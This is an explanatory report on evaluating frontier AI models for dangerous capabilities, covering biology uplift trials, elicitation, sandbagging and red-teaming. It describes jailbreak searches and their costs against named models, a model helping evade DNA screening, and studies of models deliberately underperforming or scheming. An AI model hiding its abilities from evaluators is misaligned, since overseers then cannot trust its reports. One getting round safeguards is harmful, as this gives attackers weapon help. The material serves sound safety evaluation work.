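For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The core workflow was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The staff who judged the results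 did not know who had used a model.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that models helped people finish, but its results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was with only the internet.

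The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so its failure to find a moderate effect is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

The intermediate results suggest that the models helped more. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

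Hong and colleagues then divided four of the trial's tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead is counted again at later steps. A statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that models would raise success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

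Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used only computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had science and programming backgrounds but were new to complex biological experiments, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. The two groups' tasks came from eight benchmarks in total, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

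The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This figure is actually an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

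One exception was a long virology task, where models made no real difference. People scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where models would have helped most, finding the right source.

### Why the trials differ

The gap is not due to the models, because both trials used the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The results are also closer than they appear from the headline figures. Converting the lower end of the computer-based trial's interval from odds to accuracy gives about a 2.4-fold increase, which is just inside the laboratory trial's interval. A common effect of about 2.5-fold would be compatible with both trials, though only at the edge of each interval.

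More likely, the trials tested different kinds of help. In a question-and-answer task, a novice can get the mark by copying a model's answer, but in a laboratory the novice still has to keep cells alive, notice when they look unhealthy and avoid contaminating them. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, presumably because these skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

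Novices may also have been poor at getting help from the models. In the laboratory, 40% of novices with models never uploaded an image, although much of the work is visual. Heavier use was not associated with more success at growing cells, however, so asking more questions would probably not have closed the gap. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a novice had little chance of spotting the errors.

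The computer-based trial suggests that a model's high benchmark scores carry over only partly to novices who use it on the same sort of problem. Models working alone often outscored novices using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while assisted novices scored 42.2%. The laboratory trial indicates a further loss between getting good answers and completing the physical work. An evaluator who used the benchmark score to estimate uplift in the laboratory would miss both losses.

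These results can't be assumed to hold for current models, because developers have replaced the tested models several times. The finding that models were weak at designing DNA is probably among the most outdated. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares the two trials and calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed. It reports that agents now outperform the median expert at designing DNA fragments, and cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through work related to the laboratory trial's core workflow. A lack of physical skill may still hold novices back, but a scenario in which robots do the physical work would need a different trial.

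Repeating the laboratory trial for every model is hardly practical. It scheduled 153 people for 39 four-hour sessions each, almost 24,000 hours in total, and the results came out six months after the last session. But the trial's design is less outdated than its result. More than nine in ten participants failed the core workflow, so the same tasks could still measure a large improvement, unlike a saturated quiz.

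### When a low score is enough

As a working rule, a low score on an easy proxy can rule out a scenario if the evaluator has drawn out the model's best performance. After a high score, the evaluator needs a test that resembles the scenario more closely. The rule also depends on Barnett and Thiergart's condition that the attack requires the ability tested.

The difficulty of the test matters. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could give serious help in some scenario, and has three tests to choose from.

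| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Suspicion after a fail | Suspicion after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with the model's best effort | 98% | 70% | 1.6% | 26% |
| Easy, with a poor effort | 70% | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| Hard and realistic | 40% | 2% | 13% | 83% |

Failing the easy test is strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous, since almost every dangerous model would have passed, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. With the hard test, a pass is strong evidence of danger and a fail is only weak evidence of safety. The middle row shows that an easy test is much less useful when the evaluator makes a poor effort, because a fail might mean that the model lacks the ability or only that the evaluator didn't bring it out.

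Real cases mostly support the rule. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting company Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Cheap software for running the models then closed the gap, so clearing the other 17 based on the first results would have been a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy should not clear it either, because the network was hard and AISI acknowledges that more time or different prompting might have changed the outcome.

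Irregular's results show a weakness in the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy FrontierCyber challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. These differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the assumption that a model will do worse on tasks people consider harder. An evaluator who wants to use an easy proxy should therefore check that other models that fail it also fail the harder task, rather than rely only on a person's judgement of which task is easier.

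The laboratory trial fits the rule, though less obviously. High benchmark scores justified this closer test, which did not confirm the large effect that those scores might have suggested. But its core workflow was so hard that 71 of the 76 people without models failed it, so by the table's logic, failure by the group with models is not very reassuring. Growing cells was much easier, and the models probably did help with that task. A trial meant to rule out uplift needs some tasks that people with useful help would nearly always complete.

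A developer whose model scores high does not always need to run a closer test. It can assume that the model is dangerous and move on to safeguards, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, but then it needs to test the safeguards. A closer test is worth paying for when its result could change what the developer does, such as whether it relaxes filters that obstruct legitimate biologists. The laboratory trial would be a poor basis for relaxing them today, because its participants used models from mid-2025 and its results do not rule out a more than twofold increase in success.

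## Elicitation: finding out what the model can do

A model's score can depend heavily on the tester's effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When Project Naptime gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

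Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance on a task. More elicitation might always improve the result, so a capability test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that fails the test may still be capable of the task.

### How much a failure proves

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. Someone may later find better tools or training methods. A model that narrowly fails at every component of an attack might also learn what it lacks from material it reads during the task.

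Barnett and Thiergart accept that this matters less for misuse. An evaluator worried about criminals doesn't need to find a model's true limit, only to get more out of it than the criminals could. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose these if the developer publishes the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. If the worry is the model's own behaviour, outdoing humans isn't enough, because the model might use abilities that no human has found.

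They are right that no number of failures proves inability, but they go too far in saying that a failure is not strong evidence on its own. The more likely a capable model would have been to succeed, the stronger the evidence from a failure. In the earlier example, where the test was easy and the model tried its best, a failure cut the evaluator's suspicion from 20% to 1.6%. The GPT-4 Turbo case also started from a test with almost no elicitation, so it is weak evidence of how much a careful evaluator would miss.

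Successes also need checking, because a model that memorised the solution from its training data might fail on a fresh task of the same kind. In its guidelines for testing a model's full capabilities, METR (2024) recommends that evaluators collect specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude a high score.

### Whose effort the tester imitates

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist that AISI's Science of Evaluation team has for this work. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, try a range of prompts, and record what worked and what didn't. AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what different attackers could achieve, given their skill, knowledge and computing resources. An evaluation overstates the risk if any of the evaluator's choices require effort that the attacker in the scenario couldn't make.

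| Choice | Whom it stands for | When it overstates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A version without refusal training | Someone who stole the model, retrained an open-weight one or found a reliable way round refusals | The attacker has only the finished product, and its safeguards hold |
| Better prompts and worked examples | A patient user | The prompts contain expert knowledge the attacker lacks |
| Tools and surrounding software | A competent programmer, or anyone who downloads a programmer's work | The software does a hard part of the task that the attacker couldn't automate |
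| Many attempts | Someone who can retry cheaply and check the results | A failure alerts the target, or the attacker can't recognise a success |
| A large computing budget | A group with money to spend | The attack would cost more than it is worth to the attacker |
| Further training on similar tasks | Someone with access to train the model, suitable data and the skill to use it | The attacker can use the model only through a service that doesn't offer such training |

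Refusals can make a capable model appear incapable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, describes tests of gpt-oss-120b. The version meant for release scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. After further training that removed its refusals and improved its biology skills, the model scored higher than the human experts. The developers could remove the refusals without damaging the model's general abilities. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods, it asked the company to report which failures were refusals and which reflected a lack of ability, a distinction any evaluator can make easily.

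It can be hard to tell whether a prompt helps a model show its abilities or gives away part of the solution. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to tell a model today's date or how its tools work, because one standard paragraph can supply such facts for every task. If the model lacks a fact that matters only to the task at hand, METR counts that as a real limitation. For example, if an evaluator tells the model which server has the weak password, the result reflects the evaluator's knowledge as well as the model's.

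Better software doesn't always produce gains like Project Naptime's. METR (2026) compared its own simple agent software with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It measured how long a task, in human working time, each pairing of model and software could complete. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's software in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Once a model has decent basic tools, improving them further may add little, at least for software tasks. METR also read the runs in which Claude Code or Codex did much worse, and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

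### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each of *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 2% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A tester who made only ten attempts would see no success 82% of the time, and might clear a model that would very probably succeed for an attacker who made 100.

The formula fails if the 2% is an average over very different targets. Suppose a model always breaks into one network in 50 and never into the other 49. An attacker who picks a network at random and attacks it 100 times still has a 2% chance of breaking in. If the model succeeds 4% of the time against half the networks and never against the rest, the average is also 2%, but 100 attempts give the attacker a 49% chance. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by running each task several times and reporting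 results for each task. Attempts also stop being independent when the target responds, for example by fixing the weakness that the first attack revealed.

Repetition helps most when the attacker can recognise a success. A ransomware gang knows when it has got into a network. A novice with 100 different laboratory protocols, two of which would work, may be unable to identify those two, and trying each could take weeks. A protocol picked at random still has a 2% chance of working. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model is usually wrong, and it did not improve scores when Wallace and colleagues tried it on two biology tests.

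*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback helps models that can resubmit answers. Six models could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half the runs, they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half they received only confirmation that it was saved. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback made no significant difference to success on the other three benchmarks.

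Even the results without feedback are generous to an attacker, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, and someone would still have to pick out the right one. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer kept it.

### Computing budget

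Evaluators usually limit how much work a model can do on a task, often by capping the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. A low cap can hide what the model is able to do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher cap cost about $10 on average. If each attempt had a 2% chance of working, a success would cost about $500, which wouldn't deter a gang that demands ransoms from hospitals.

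The token cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, leading models can complete cyber tasks that take an expert about two hours, with an 80% success rate. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours. AISI's estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months used the lower cap. With the higher one, the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper. Longer tasks need more tokens: an agent uses thousands on work that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which mainly lowers the results of newer models, because they could otherwise have finished those tasks.

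More computing doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
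| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the programming and computer tasks may be small only because the usual budgets were already large. That explanation doesn't fit HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

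An evaluator can't assume that a larger budget will help, even on software tasks. When METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the result barely changed. The safest course is to raise the budget on a sample of tasks and check whether the result changes.

### Further training

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw it after release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that a rigorous assessment of such a release should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

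Wallace and colleagues did this by playing an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make gpt-oss-120b better at hacking challenges and at biology tasks using a web browser. After METR's review, they added biology protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had beaten experts on three of four biology tests but not on finding such errors.

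The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four biology tests and did worse on the rest. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it.

This is strong evidence about the attacker Wallace and colleagues assumed, because OpenAI used its best training methods on its own model. It is weaker evidence about a state with more money, or about someone with better methods in a few years. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated the added risk in one respect, because they compared their retrained model with rival open-weight models that they had not retrained. Some of its small lead may come from the retraining.

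Training can also fail to reveal abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do better with a strategy no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, and that it might need more examples than the evaluator has. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can supply examples of an attack that humans haven't discovered. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it does need practice tasks that somebody can score, and those tasks shouldn't be so similar to the test that the model learns the answers.

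### Deliberate underperformance

All these methods assume that the model is trying to perform well. A model that sandbags conceals what it can do, and an evaluator who misses this may underestimate the danger. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can underperform selectively when instructed to, and that some have done so without instruction as part of wider scheming. The uninstructed cases come from scenarios that researchers constructed, and neither finding shows that a released model has hidden a dangerous ability in a real evaluation.

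A model can underperform without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), notes that training to remove refusals might remove only the explicit ones and leave a model that complies but does poor work. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail.

Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests. It gave the three honest models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team spent up to 160 working hours reading answers, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models. When it could also train the models, it classified two of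 the five correctly.

Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement was not reliable evidence of sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may not care whether it was sandbagging, since the higher score is the relevant one. Fine-tuning also worked best in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), where researchers trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities hidden this way may be easier to recover than abilities a model hides through its own reasoning.

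Underperformance may also be detectable from which questions a model fails. Under the item-response model, an AI that passes hard items should pass most easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored how improbable each AI model's pattern of passes and failures was, and set the cut-off to flag 10% of honest models. They used prompts to make models change their behaviour on HarmBench, either in one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The method detected at least 80% of these selective cases under every version of the prompt.

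The method did worse when models changed their behaviour on every item, because the result looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Under two of three versions of the prompt, it caught only 18–20% of these cases. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84%, and the two checks together caught at least 94%. But the prompts told the models to be as cautious as possible on a refusal test, which is different from hiding a skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues haven't tested the method on a model trained to evade it.

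A flag is a reason to investigate a model, not proof that it is sandbagging. If five models in 100 sandbag selectively, a method that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags about 10% of the others will flag four or five sandbaggers and nine or ten honest models.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can also suggest deliberate underperformance. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, so a score of 10 suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Forensic psychologists use this principle to detect people who fake memory loss or other impairments, but it works less well for AI. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favour answers in a particular position, such as the first, instead of avoiding correct ones. Always choosing the first option gives a score of about 25 if the answers are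 shuffled, so evaluators should check which positions a model chose as well as its total score.

### When to stop

Elicitation could continue indefinitely, so an evaluator needs a stopping rule. METR's guidelines recommend developing elicitation methods on a set of practice tasks and saving a separate set for the final test. The evaluator reads the failures on the practice tasks and sorts them by cause.

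Some failures have nothing to do with ability, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, or a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. The evaluator should fix all these, even if they first appear in the final test. Other failures are real limitations, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, and the evaluator should try to overcome these on the practice tasks only. Habits that help with some tasks and hurt with others, such as checking every step until the budget runs out, fall between these two groups. The evaluator can correct them each time they occur or treat them like real limitations.

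Evaluators can stop working on the practice tasks once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses and had not tested them experimentally, but they force evaluators to read what the model did. *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

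AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" for computing, which it would find by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues treat a performance curve as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all ten models they examined on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. An evaluator who has to stop there should report the score as a minimum.

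Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to fall as the token budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. Stopping where the cost per success is lowest makes sense for attackers who want a profit, but a state might be willing to pay more.

Because some ability will probably remain hidden, the evaluator also needs a safety margin. Suppose a decision changes when a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and users of earlier models eventually doubled the evaluator's success rates. The evaluator should then act at 5%. A margin can't make up for very poor elicitation, though. Allowing for a jump as large as GPT-4 Turbo's, from 5% to 71%, would mean acting at 0.7%, and the evaluator would need more than 400 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success at that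 rate. Improving the elicitation would usually take fewer resources.

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that their margin is large enough. Others can check both statements. Before the test, a colleague can give the evaluators a model with a deliberately hidden ability and see whether their procedure finds it. Afterwards, a second team can try to beat their score. Users will also try to get better results for as long as the model is available, with far more time than the evaluators had. If users do much better than the margin allowed for, the developer should reconsider the original decision and use a wider margin for the next model.

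## Red-teaming: searching for failures and attacking safeguards

Even a thorough account of a model's abilities doesn't establish whether users of the finished product can access them, or what else might go wrong that the tests don't cover. Evaluators investigate both questions by red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs and situations that make a system fail. Exploratory red-teaming is an open-ended search for failures that nobody has listed. Directed red-teaming attacks the safeguards for a stated threat model to find out how much effort it takes to get past them. A company's claim that it "red-teamed" a model is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which kind.

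### Open-ended search

People who know a subject or a group of users well, such as virologists or nurses, are good at exploratory work because they recognise bad answers that other testers would accept. They need enough time for long conversations and access to the product as users will get it, since some failures come from a combination of features. The work has no natural end, so a sensible team sets a fixed number of hours and records which areas it covered.

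A finding is any behaviour that another tester can reproduce and that someone responsible for the product would want to know about. This definition is loose, but without one a company can easily set aside doubts like those OpenAI's testers had about the sycophantic GPT-4o.

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with both benchmarks and questioning by its virologists. It had access from 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. On the DNA-screening task, where an early variant rarely refused, SecureBio found that the model sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one but still helped evade the screening. Counting only refusals would have recorded this as ordinary help, while checking only for dangerous sequences would have recorded it as safe. SecureBio concluded that the swap can reduce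 the direct risk, but that the help could still transfer to dangerous sequences.

### Attacks for a stated threat model

In a directed attack, the threat model determines what counts as a finding. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that someone with a basic scientific education would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic therefore looks mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards that work on most requests in a subject.

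In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an earlier version of its filters. Participants could see how well each answer scored, which a real attacker could not. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

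Anthropic counted only complete sets of answers as universal jailbreaks. That makes sense if its threat model is right, but if a short exchange is enough to help someone build a weapon, the 339 matter more than the four. Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty and says its protection is weaker against threats that need little guidance.

Skilled attackers usually want payment. Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and the top reward comes to $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 prize fund for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies.

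### Average rate, worst case and cost

The average failure rate, meaning the share of attack attempts that succeed, is a poor measure of an attacker's prospects because attackers choose their inputs and reuse whatever works. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of attempts, and an attacker needs 40 answers. Model A fails unpredictably, so each answer takes 100 attempts on average and all 40 take about 4,000. Model B always fails against one attack in 100 and never against the rest, so the attacker needs about 100 attempts to find that attack and 39 more to get the remaining answers. Model A takes almost 30 times as many attempts to exploit, although the average failure rates are identical.

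The average also depends on who is attacking. In a contest Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. All the breaks came from 1,179 people, who averaged 133 each. A determined criminal is probably more like them than like the three-quarters of participants who broke nothing.

A worst-case measure records only whether any attack succeeded. In a 2025 contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI, participants got every model to produce every forbidden behaviour many times. This refutes any claim that a model could not be made to misbehave, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between the models, because they all failed.

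A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards within ten attempts about half the time. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be just under 7%, which might look acceptable as an average.

Gray Swan's tracker reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model, so its figures are averages. GPT-6.2 Astra's figures are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while those for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan collects attacks through its contests and keeps the benchmark items private to keep them out of training data. This makes the tracker useful for comparing the 54 models on it, but a reader can't tell from the 1.4% whether GPT-6.2 Astra fails like model A or like model B.

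The time or money needed to break through a model's safeguards is the measure that most closely matches a threat model, because a scenario can specify the attacker's budget. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies uses the time his team took to attack a model, which he calls a rough metric. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, uses the cost in dollars.

### What FAR.AI found in July 2026

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the safeguards of four leading models. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes 1,500 attacks built from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. The team assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in any one of five subjects: chemical, biological,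 radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

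Timm and colleagues made each plain request ten times, with no attack added. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one, so a refusal benchmark that used these requests would have given them the same score. But breaking one model's safeguards cost at least 50 times as much as breaking the other's.

The dollar figures cover only the developers' charges for queries. They exclude the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's working time, and any accounts lost to the developer's monitoring. Someone who has to build the tools first can use the figures to compare how hard the models are to break, but not to estimate the full cost of breaking one.

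Even the query cost depends on the method of calculation. The $58 and $278 are averages, the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who wants only one and stops on finding it:

cost ≈ price per query × attacks tried × queries per attack.

This attacker tries each attack on 8 requests and tests it on about 100 only if at least half of the 8 work. If 5% of attacks pass the first stage, the average is about 13 queries per attack instead of 103. The cost model also counts near-duplicates as less than a full discovery, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas. Under these assumptions, a universal jailbreak in a single subject cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude biology, where random search found no universal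 jailbreak for any of the four models. For an attacker who skips the first stage, the costs rose to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same under all these assumptions, so the ranking is much better supported than the claim that both were broken for under $300.

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of random attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Both kinds of attack worked best against the same models and subjects, so low-effort random attacks seem good enough to find where safeguards are weak, but they badly understate how weak those safeguards are.

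Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Their automated judge also missed about 24% of the successful attacks that people identified in a sample. They describe the comparison as a minimum standard, since a model that fails it lacks defences that competitors already use, but one that passes may still be insecure.

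### Results with and without safeguards

Testing a model only with its safeguards in place does not show what would happen if someone bypassed them, stole the model or legitimately received its weights. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, March 2025) proposed that companies report results both with and without safeguards, and found that they rarely did. Different combinations of the two results have different implications.

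| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Release through the developer's service | Open release of weights | If someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Model refuses | Probably safe | Probably safe | Little added danger |
| No dangerous ability found | Model complies | May be safe, but later models need better safeguards | May be safe | Little added danger |
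| Dangerous ability found | Model refuses | May be safe, with restrictions on access | Unsafe | The thief gets the ability, so security is vital |
| Dangerous ability found | Model complies | Unsafe until the safeguards improve | Unsafe | The thief gets the ability, so security is vital |

The third row describes many current models. Filters run on the developer's service, so they don't protect stolen weights, and a thief can train away the model's refusals. A good result with safeguards therefore doesn't show that the model would be safe if stolen. The top two rows depend on good elicitation, which is especially important before an open release because the developer can't undo the release.

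Bowen and colleagues illustrated the scheme with four models from 2024. They estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models would answer, and compliance from 39 more openly dangerous ones. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the first set, but o1 complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with about half. Each model's row depends on the highest ability score considered acceptable. If the limit is 60%, o1 belongs in the third row and GPT-4o in the fourth. If it is 80%, o1 belongs in the first row and GPT-4o in the second.

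The 39 requests involved no attack, and FAR.AI's later results show that plain requests reveal little. For a model with dangerous abilities, the "with safeguards" result should come from a directed attack. Bowen and colleagues also ask for this, as a separate test of whether users can get around the safeguards. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark similarly scores each system normally and under attack by the same criteria, according to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*.

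Evaluators can also use the unprotected model to measure how much an attack degrades the answers. Anthropic scored answers by how many important details they contained. On average across the eight questions, successful jailbreaks produced 4.8 details and a model without refusals produced 7.0. Anthropic takes this as evidence that jailbreaks often make the model less useful. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, as Anthropic points out, so a patient attacker might have closed much of the gap.

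Safeguards come in layers, and evaluators learn more by removing them one at a time. SecureBio did this with GPT-6.2 Astra and found weak refusals behind the model's filters.

### Turning a finding into evidence

A single alarming conversation shows only that a failure happened once. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A tester should therefore repeat the attempt in fresh conversations, then try the same approach on other requests in the same subject. An attack that works once in 50 attempts on one request is a much smaller problem than one that works nearly every time on all the requests tested.

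*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how graders at Scale AI score the request before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. Timm and colleagues used blind scoring to check their automated judge. When the judge disagreed with a human label, a reviewer who saw only the request and the response labelled the exchange again. The reviewers overturned 18 of the 84 disputed human labels, so about a fifth of the judge's apparent errors were human mistakes.

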